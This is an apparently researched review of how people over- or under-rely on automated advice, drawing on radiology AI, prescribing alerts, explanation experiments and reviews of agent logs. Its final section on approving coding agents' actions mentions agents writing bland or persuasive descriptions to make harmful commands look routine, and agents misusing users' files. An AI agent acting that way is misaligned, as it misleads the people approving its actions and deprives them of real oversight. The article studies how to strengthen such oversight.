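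If the effect holds at much lower prevalence, sorting scans would lead radiologists to miss more of the few cancers in the tagged list. It might help them with the rest, where they found cancer in about one in 70 scans, but that benefit could be small. Evans and colleagues inserted cases that raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%, and they thought this was unlikely to have changed how the radiologists searched. Removing the word "normal" from the screen would not prevent the effect if radiologists still read the same sorted list.

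### High prevalence and AI support at Karolinska

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested the effects of prevalence and AI support using the same images. The study used mammograms of 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial program that scored each scan from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas.

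| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women not recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI, half with cancer | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI, half with cancer | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists in the study caught many more cancers than the original screeners and recalled many more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for recall. The results may also differ because the original screeners were different radiologists, who were assessing real patients and had access to their medical background.

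The AI partly reversed this change. For the AI's score, the researchers used a cut-off that matched the caution of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI's help, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. After seeing the AI's result, the two readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to unsuspicious and only six in the other direction. About a third of those 168 women had cancer.

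Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish a shift towards the AI's threshold, which trades missed cancers against false alarms, from overreliance that only adds mistakes. A threshold shift can be worthwhile, since a screening programme might accept a few more misses among low-risk women to spare many others a needless recall. Their figures look mostly like a threshold shift, but there were still 39 women with cancer whom the radiologists no longer recalled.

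### Embolisms in scans that the AI called negative

Radiologists may also rely more on a reassuring result as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed an American hospital system that introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, the scan moved to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert. Otherwise, it kept its place and showed a grey indicator, which is somewhere between no message and an explicit "normal".

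For 53,880 scans, the researchers had both the AI's result and the radiologist's diagnosis. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 1.8% of the scans that the AI called negative. That is roughly 850 scans, or about 15% of all the embolisms they diagnosed with the AI in use, so they were clearly not accepting every negative result. (The figure is 2.8% if each radiologist counts equally, because those who read few scans disagreed more often.)

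Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the drop could reflect learning, if radiologists found that the AI was usually right, or automation bias. The share of negative results that radiologists overrode stayed between 2% and 3% on average, although it fell steadily for the typical radiologist.

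These data can't show whether the grey indicator made radiologists look less carefully. The study used the radiologist's own report as the diagnosis, so an embolism that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as agreement that there was none. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7 hours, but it includes all the waiting, so it wouldn't reveal whether radiologists spent two minutes less on the images. The overall rate of diagnosed embolisms stayed at about 10%, but the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so a change in patients could have hidden a change in how radiologists read the scans.

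The researchers could fairly easily add a missing comparison by running the AI on the 54,150 scans from before its introduction. This would show how often radiologists with no indicator to reassure them had found embolisms in scans the AI would have marked negative. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction across sites to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill.

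### Counting the cancers that a label hid

PRAIM has the same limitation. If the AI tagged a scan showing cancer as "normal" and neither radiologist flagged it, the woman was not recalled and the study recorded no cancer. Finding these cases takes years of follow-up, because the cancers are diagnosed either between screenings, as interval cancers, or at a later screening.

Interval cancers alone would be an imprecise measure. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* gives rates of 8.4 to 21.1 per 10,000 screenings for programmes that screen every two years. At those rates, the AI group would have about 220 to 550 interval cancers, and 16 extra ones would be hard to detect among them. Many interval cancers also weren't visible at the previous screening, so no label could have caused a reader to miss them.

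Researchers would therefore need to re-examine the original images. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes a Norwegian review of 1,225 cancers found at screening, in which reviewers judged that 22% had been obvious on the previous mammogram. The reviewers knew that each woman had cancer, and a faint shadow looks more obvious in hindsight. A fairer review would mix the earlier scans with scans of healthy women and not tell the reviewers who was later diagnosed.

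The count also needs a comparison group, since radiologists miss visible cancers without AI too. Eisemann and colleagues planned a follow-up after two to three years, which can compare the two groups' outcomes among women whose scans the AI rated normal. It could also show whether radiologists were right to reject about half of the safety-net alerts. But some control-group radiologists had already seen the tag in their list. A programme could avoid this problem by hiding the tag on a random sample of qualifying scans, then following all the women for the same length of time.

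## Prescribing software that misses a danger or warns of a false one

A doctor can often look up in under a minute whether a drug is safe for a patient, while it can take years to find out whether a "normal" tag hid a cancer. Researchers who study prescribing can therefore choose cases with a known right answer and record whether anyone looked for it.

When a doctor enters a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's records and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a harmful dose or two drugs that interact badly. The doctor can then cancel the prescription or override the alert, often by giving a reason. If the software finds no problem, the prescription goes through without an alert.

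Doctors know the software checks every prescription, so they can easily assume that a prescription is safe if no alert appears. But a missing alert can also mean that the software has no rule for the danger, that it has malfunctioned, or that the hospital has turned off alerts at that level of severity. For example, Knight (2019) studied a medical centre that raised its threshold for drug-interaction alerts from "intermediate" to "severe". After such a change, an intermediate interaction and a harmless pair of drugs look the same on the screen.

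### Nine patients, each with one dangerous prescription

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured the effects of missing and false alerts against a no-label baseline. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree used a simulated system to prescribe for nine fictional patients each, from a short history and a list of three or eight medicines.

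Each list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students had to prescribe every medicine except those they believed to be wrong, and they could open a standard drug reference within the system at any time.

For three patients, the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, it was off, and the researchers told the students this and advised them to use the reference. The researchers had also told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check.

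| | Software off | Correct alert | Missing alert plus false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students therefore caught 51% of the dangers without the software, 92% when it raised an alert and 22% when it did not. The researchers assigned patients to conditions at random, so all three rates come from the same set of dangerous prescriptions. The rates therefore suit the break-even formula better than the radiology results do, because the AI's errors in radiology often fell on unusually easy or hard cases. With these rates, the software would have to miss about 59% of dangerous prescriptions before students caught fewer with it than without it.

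In the experiment, the software missed half of the dangers, but students still did slightly better with it, letting through 44% of the dangers compared with 49% without it. However, its false alerts led students to withhold safe medicine more often. Across all the patients for whom the software was on, they withheld the safe medicine 36% of the time, compared with 7% when it was off.

### Which error did more harm

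How much worse the false alert was than the missing alert depends on the measure, as in Bernstein's X-ray study. The false alert raised the error rate by 57 percentage points, about twice the missing alert's 29. But of the decisions students would otherwise have got right, the two turned similar shares into errors, about 61% for the false alert and about 56% for the missing one.

The consequences for patients also differ. After a missing alert, the patient receives a drug that could injure or kill them, while after a false alert they go without a medicine they need. Lyell and colleagues rated the severity of errors after missing alerts but not after false ones, so their results can't show which were worse for patients overall.

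A more serious weakness is that the missing alert and the false alert always came together. Students who had just dealt with a false alert may have thought they had found the problem with this patient and stopped looking, especially if they had noticed that earlier lists each contained only one danger. In that case, the false alert caused some of the extra omission errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed a condition where the software missed the danger and raised no other alert. Advising students to use the reference when the software was off may also have made them more careful than usual, which would exaggerate the harm from both errors.

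Neither task complexity nor interruptions clearly changed how often students prescribed the dangerous medicine when the software was wrong. They prescribed it for 79% of patients with three medicines and 75% of those with eight. In some of the shorter cases, the system interrupted students while they were reading the reference and made them calculate a dose. They prescribed the dangerous medicine in 79% of these cases, the same rate as without the interruption.

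Workload may still matter. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their harder cases weren't hard enough, since students working without the software missed about as many dangers on the long lists as on the short ones. After an interruption, the half-finished prescription was still on the screen to remind students where they were. The students also had no time limit and no other patients waiting.

### Students who didn't look, and students who looked and still erred

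The system also logged every time a student opened the reference. A follow-up analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), used this log to compare what students checked with what they prescribed. It left out the cases with interruptions.

| The dangerous medicine | Software off | Correct alert | Missing alert |
|---|---|---|---|
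| Students who looked it up | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Error rate among those who looked it up | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Error rate among those who did not | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the software missed the danger, students were a third as likely to look up the medicine as when the software was off. Of the 185 errors that followed a missing alert, 168 came from students who had not opened the relevant page. The other 17 came from students who had opened it and prescribed the medicine even though the page contained enough information to identify the danger.

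When an alert was false, students looked up the wrongly flagged medicine 49% of the time, probably because the alert named the medicine to check and linked to the reference. About 46% of those who looked withheld the safe medicine anyway, as did 83% of those who didn't look. These error rates happened to match those for missing alerts. But because more students looked than when alerts were missing, those who looked made up a larger share of the errors, 51 out of 147.

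These figures support both accounts of how a wrong label does harm. Most students who missed a danger had not looked it up, while many who obeyed a false alert had opened a page that contradicted it. Lyell and colleagues call the second failure "looking-but-not-seeing". They can't tell whether those students read the page carelessly or understood it but trusted the alert more. Even with the software off, about a third of the students who looked up the dangerous medicine still prescribed it, so the software can't be the only reason people overlook information in a reference.

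The drop in look-ups also can't explain all the extra omission errors. The missing alert raised the overall error rate in these cases from 47% to 77%. Suppose it stopped some students from looking and prompted no others to look. Even if every student who stopped looking made an error, the rate would have reached only about 69%. The remaining eight points must then come from students who wouldn't have opened the reference in either condition, but who spotted the danger more often when the software was off.

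These students may have thought less about the patient when they believed the software was checking. An earlier analysis of the same experiment gives this idea some support, because students who made omission errors reported a lower mental workload than those who didn't. Alternatively, they may have felt a slight doubt and ignored it because no alert appeared, which is the raised diagnostic threshold that Alberdi and colleagues describe. A log of page views can't distinguish between these explanations.

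Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that students made errors because they checked the reference less, but students who already suspected a medicine were probably more likely to look it up. The difference in error rates between those who looked and those who didn't may therefore exaggerate how much the reference helped.

### Checking took less than a minute

The medical students could check the software by opening a page of the reference, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's "normal" can look at the image again but may need a CT scan or a biopsy to settle the question. The students typically took under three minutes to prescribe three medicines for a patient. When they used the reference, they spent about a third of that time on it, or a little under a minute.

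Students nevertheless failed to look up 85% of the dangerous medicines that the software missed, so making a check quick is not enough to ensure that people do it. Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference in the six cases that the follow-up analysed, despite being told to double-check. The time and effort that checking takes still affect how much people rely on automation, but someone who has no particular doubt may not think a check is worth even 20 seconds.

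A failure to check is also easier to detect in prescribing than in mammography. The eye-tracking data in Taib's mammography study could not show whether readers had examined a tumour and dismissed it. The prescribing log records whether a student opened the page that contains the answer. An employer could similarly log whether people approving an AI agent's deletions opened each folder, but the log would not show whether they understood what they saw.

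### How often clinicians override alerts

The students followed almost two thirds of the false alerts, but clinicians at work override most alerts, true or false. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode about 80% of these alerts on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies.

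Many of these overrides are correct, because drugs that could interact rarely harm the patient. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals, identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 caused harm. If software raised an alert for each one, about one alert in 186 would warn of real harm. Li, Baker and Quirk found in *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* that only a quarter of potential interactions were clinically relevant.

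The share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely between hospitals and types of alert. EHRIntelligence describes a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts recommending a different dose because of a patient's kidney function. The researchers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate. In Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, but reviewers who checked patients' charts judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Across the studies in O'Sullivan's review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%.

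Edrees and colleagues found that clinicians accepted about 4% of alerts and inappropriately overrode about 52%. Even if every accepted alert was justified, these figures suggest that clinicians acted on only about 7% of the alerts that called for action, whereas the students acted on 92% of true alerts. However, the reviewers judged overrides by their own standard of what a clinician should have done, and most of the interactions behind the inappropriate overrides would probably have harmed nobody.

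Studies of patient outcomes suggest that the alerts achieve little overall. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of such an interaction to a 34% increase.

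### Do more alerts weaken the response to important ones?

**Alert fatigue** is the tendency of clinicians to dismiss alerts regardless of their importance when they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign of it. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a stand-in.

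A high override rate may mean that many alerts should be rejected, as with the unanswered alerts in air traffic control. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue caused the overrides, clinicians would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. They cite a study in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides in total, which suggests that clinicians underestimated the danger of interactions. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline.

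Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used health records to test whether clinicians were overloaded or had become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, they found that clinicians paid less attention to individual alerts when a visit produced more of them. This is a correlation, and visits with many alerts may involve sicker patients, whose care leaves doctors less time for each warning.

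But clinicians don't ignore all alerts equally. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software had three levels of alert. Staff intercepted prescriptions after 97% of "mandatory" alerts, 54% of some 68,000 "warnings" and 1% of some 52,000 "reminders". They may have had little choice about the mandatory alerts, but they still acted on more than half of the warnings, so the many useless reminders had not stopped them from responding to more serious alerts. Without figures from before the reminders existed, nobody can tell whether staff would otherwise have acted on more of the warnings.

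This experience of bad alerts may partly explain why the students and working clinicians differed. The students saw one alert per patient whenever the software was on, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate. Clinicians who have dismissed hundreds of irrelevant alerts are probably much less likely to withhold a safe medicine because of a false alert, and more likely to ignore a true one.

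It is harder to predict how this experience changes the way they respond when no alert appears. Clinicians who distrust the software may do their own checking. One hospital clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* called the alerts ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts". But software that warns about almost everything should miss very little, so the absence of an alert is better evidence of safety. The prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* complained of excessive alerts and also mentioned the risk of relying on the system too much.

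When a hospital turns off its less serious alerts to reduce false alarms, the software no longer warns of the real dangers among them. If clinicians act on only 1% of those alerts, turning them off directly causes few extra misses. It could cause more if doctors don't know the alerts are off and take a blank screen to mean that the software has checked for those dangers too.

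## Explanations attached to wrong advice

Few of the medical students looked up a dangerous drug when no alert appeared. A labeller could save overseers from having to look things up by giving its reasons in the prompt. Suppose it marks the request to delete "archive_old" as "routine" and adds a reason. The reason might be "old archive, not opened since January", which is true and makes the wrong label more convincing, and so probably more harmful. Or it might be "every file also exists in the folder invoices_backup", which could expose the wrong label, because the employee can open that folder and find it empty. Researchers have tested both kinds of reasons.

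### Heatmaps that pointed outside the lungs

The Hospitalist describes a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

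Clinicians reviewed the first two cases without AI and the next six with an AI's predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

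| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved without AI. The biased AI lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of them, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

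The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Ignoring the AI would have brought their accuracy back to about 73%, but it stayed lower, so many of them evidently kept relying on it.

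Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. Someone who sees a coloured collarbone has to know that the colour marks what the model used, then infer that a model using bones to detect pneumonia is unreliable. The participants had only three biased cases to work this out, and radiologists might have done better. Even a clinician who made the inference would have had to diagnose the patient unaided.

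The biased AI reduced accuracy mainly by lowering specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The trial is therefore mostly evidence that heatmaps don't protect people from false alarms, and much weaker evidence about whether they would help when the AI wrongly calls a patient normal.

Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is usually right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation similar to a heatmap raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

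### Reasons that support the AI's answer, right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), an influential earlier study, suggests that explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The study used items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for reviews and 65% for the LSAT. Some workers saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for the LSAT question.

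On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the highlights supporting that answer were added. The highlights barely changed average accuracy, but they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The written arguments had the same effects on the LSAT questions.

We would expect this if the reasons only support the AI's answer. When a review opened with praise and ended in complaints, an AI that wrongly rated it positive would highlight the praise, and a reader could stop reading there. Among people who mentioned using the highlights, about three in ten said they used them to read faster. Highlighting evidence for both answers seemed to reduce the problem but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own.

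On the book reviews, however, highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. People found out after every item whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on books were obvious. All these results for wrong advice come from few items, since the AI gave eight wrong answers in each set of reviews and seven in the LSAT questions.

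### When a reason makes checking cheaper

Results like these led many researchers to conclude that explanations can't reduce **overreliance** (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the effect depends on how much work the explanation saves.

In their account, a person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but risks a mistake, while doing the task alone takes the most effort. The effort of checking depends on the explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against how much they value a correct answer, not necessarily consciously, and choose the option that seems best on balance.

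An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task. Following a written argument about an LSAT question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question, so someone who doesn't want to work through the question has little reason to work through the argument, and accepts the AI's answer. If this is right, explanations will help more when the task is harder or the explanation is easier to check, and people will accept fewer wrong answers when a correct one is worth more.

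Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's suggested route drawn as a line through the maze. If the suggested exit was wrong, the line crossed a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way alone was hard, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. People given the route in words (such as "left, up, right") did no better than with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

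In another study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits more, out of 100, for a drawn route than for a written one. This supports the idea that people value explanations because they save effort.

Disagreeing with an AI also means doing the work of correcting it, which discouraged people in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. If an employee can approve a deletion with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, they may approve a mistaken deletion even when the AI's reason for it is easy to check.

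Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a drawn route is a complete proof, so if the exit is wrong, the flaw must be visible somewhere on the line. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, which real AI systems don't provide. Jabbour's heatmaps showed which areas of the X-ray the model had used, but not the steps from them to the diagnosis.

The simulated AI was also wrong on one maze in five, so checking was often worthwhile. In the example with 10,000 deletion requests, only about one "routine" label in 940 is wrong. If checking a reason takes five seconds and always reveals the mistake, the employee spends nearly 80 minutes on checks for each harmful request found. That is worthwhile if losing an archive means losing a day's work. If each check takes two minutes, the employee spends about 31 hours, which is more than a day's work, so accepting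 the label makes more sense.

People may not start even an easy check, as the prescribing log showed, but one version of the maze made the check unnecessary by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. A labeller could similarly show the number of files with no other copy beside the word "routine", but that number would have to come from a separate check that doesn't share the labeller's mistake. The blue line worked because the experimenters' software had the location of the AI's error, and a labeller with equivalent information would not have called the deletion routine.

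### A justification or the source text

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people an AI's explanation with giving them the source text to check its answers against. In the study, 162 online participants judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

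| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |

The two calculated rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though people with the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as people with the article. They also rejected fewer correct answers, which offset most of the effect on their overall accuracy.

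If only 1% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the best overall accuracy, at about 97%, while missing most of the errors. A firm that judged its labeller by how often employees made the right decision could therefore conclude that persuasive explanations were working well.

This is strong evidence that a confident justification can lower the catch rate. However, people in the explanation group couldn't open the article, so their results show how far people believe a justification when it is all they have, but not whether it would stop them from checking evidence they could reach. No group saw the verdict "correct" without reasons, so we also can't tell how much of the effect came from the reasons and how much from the verdict.

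The participants also had good reason to trust the explanations. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers prompted the model to justify the answer. Even so, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, which probably helped people catch some errors. A firm could easily make the same mistake by asking a model to explain why a deletion is routine before anyone has established that it is.

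The three paragraphs contained no verdict, so people had to reach their own. They judged answers faster than the group with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm an answer, people preferred to reject it. This happened mainly with answers that drew on several parts of the article. For an employee approving deletions, the equivalent would be a few extra refusals, which do much less harm than losing an archive if they are not too frequent.

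People who saw the AI explanations also placed more trust in the AI that produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. They rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs. A reason attached to one "routine" label might similarly raise an employee's trust in the whole system.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of related studies, also reports that people rely less on wrong answers that cite sources, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In one of the reviewed studies, people who saw explanations also asked fewer follow-up questions, which suggests less scrutiny. Blanchard and colleagues think sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel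 complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also point out that most of this research records whether people relied on an answer but not whether they doubted or checked it.

### Reviewing the steps an agent took

An AI agent's explanation is often a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find errors in such records. It used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a written log with screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

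In the first study, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The log contained the information they needed, but many participants found it long and repetitive.

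The second study tested three ways of summarising the log. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each type of summary was tested on only two wrong answers, and these were different for each type, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

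In their comments, participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can reassure people even if the agent carried out one step badly. For example, an agent might list the folders that nobody has opened for a year, exclude any with "current" in the name and propose to delete the rest. An employee could approve of every step and still lose the invoices. The participants had read the explanation and taken it as evidence that the answer was right, so their mistake is closer to looking and discounting than to failing to look.

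For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. Each requirement got a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each item linked to the relevant part of the log. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

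| | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants that could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is the only one of these three effects whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

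That rise may come from false reassurance in the display. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these prominent ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. Approval prompts could link claims to evidence in the same way, but a tick based only on the agent's claim gives the overseer no independent evidence.

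The study may understate how much a better display could help. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would narrow the gap between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when people see it. **Cognitive forcing** means designing the interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. They might have to give their own answer first, or wait before the AI's explanation appears. In the cost-benefit account, this makes accepting the advice take more effort.

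Buçinca and colleagues (2021), as described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, tested such designs on decisions about food. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than with ordinary explanations, but also fewer of its correct ones, so some of the benefit came from relying on the AI less in general. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A firm that chose its approval prompt based on employees' preferences might therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

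Forcing also takes time, most of it on harmless items. In the deletion example, the labeller marks about 9,400 requests "routine". If deciding first adds ten seconds to each, the total is about 26 hours, slightly more than employees spend on the false alarms. This would also cancel much of the time that "routine" labels are supposed to save. A firm could limit the delay by requiring a first decision only for irreversible deletions, because ten seconds is small compared with the permanent loss of a file.

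Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect people either, since Pesapane's radiologists often abandoned a correct first reading for the AI's wrong answer. Their first readings at least made these switches detectable. If an approval system recorded an employee's decision before and after the label appeared, the firm could count how often a wrong "routine" label changed a refusal into an approval. That count would miss cases where employees decided carelessly the first time because they knew a label was coming.

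## People approving an AI agent's actions

Many real people are in the position of the employee who approves an AI agent's deletions. Most are programmers whose agents edit files and run commands on their computers. In 2026, two companies that make such agents published figures on how well requests for approval get reviewed, and two small experiments varied how an agent asks for permission.

### What the overseer sees

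Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. In an example from the company's documentation, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, "npm test". The user can refuse the command, approve only this command, approve it and stop the program asking about similar ones, or approve it and leave later decisions to an automated check.

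The prompt doesn't rate the risk, so it is close to the no-label baseline. But the agent writes the description, and a bland description can make a harmful command look routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated check excludes these descriptions because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action. Users still see them when they approve actions themselves. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users of its code editor to review the commands, paths and accounts, "not only the agent's explanation".

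Sometimes the command doesn't reveal the danger either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. One of its examples is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user has to open the file to judge the request. The paper concluded that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had told them too little (some reports had both problems). These counts can't show how often approval prompts fail, because people rarely post about a command they correctly refused.

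Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that lets the command run but holds back its changes to files and shows them to the user before making them permanent. The user then judges the command's actual effects instead of a prediction. This works for deleted or overwritten files, but nobody can take back a password that the agent has already read and sent, so the system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

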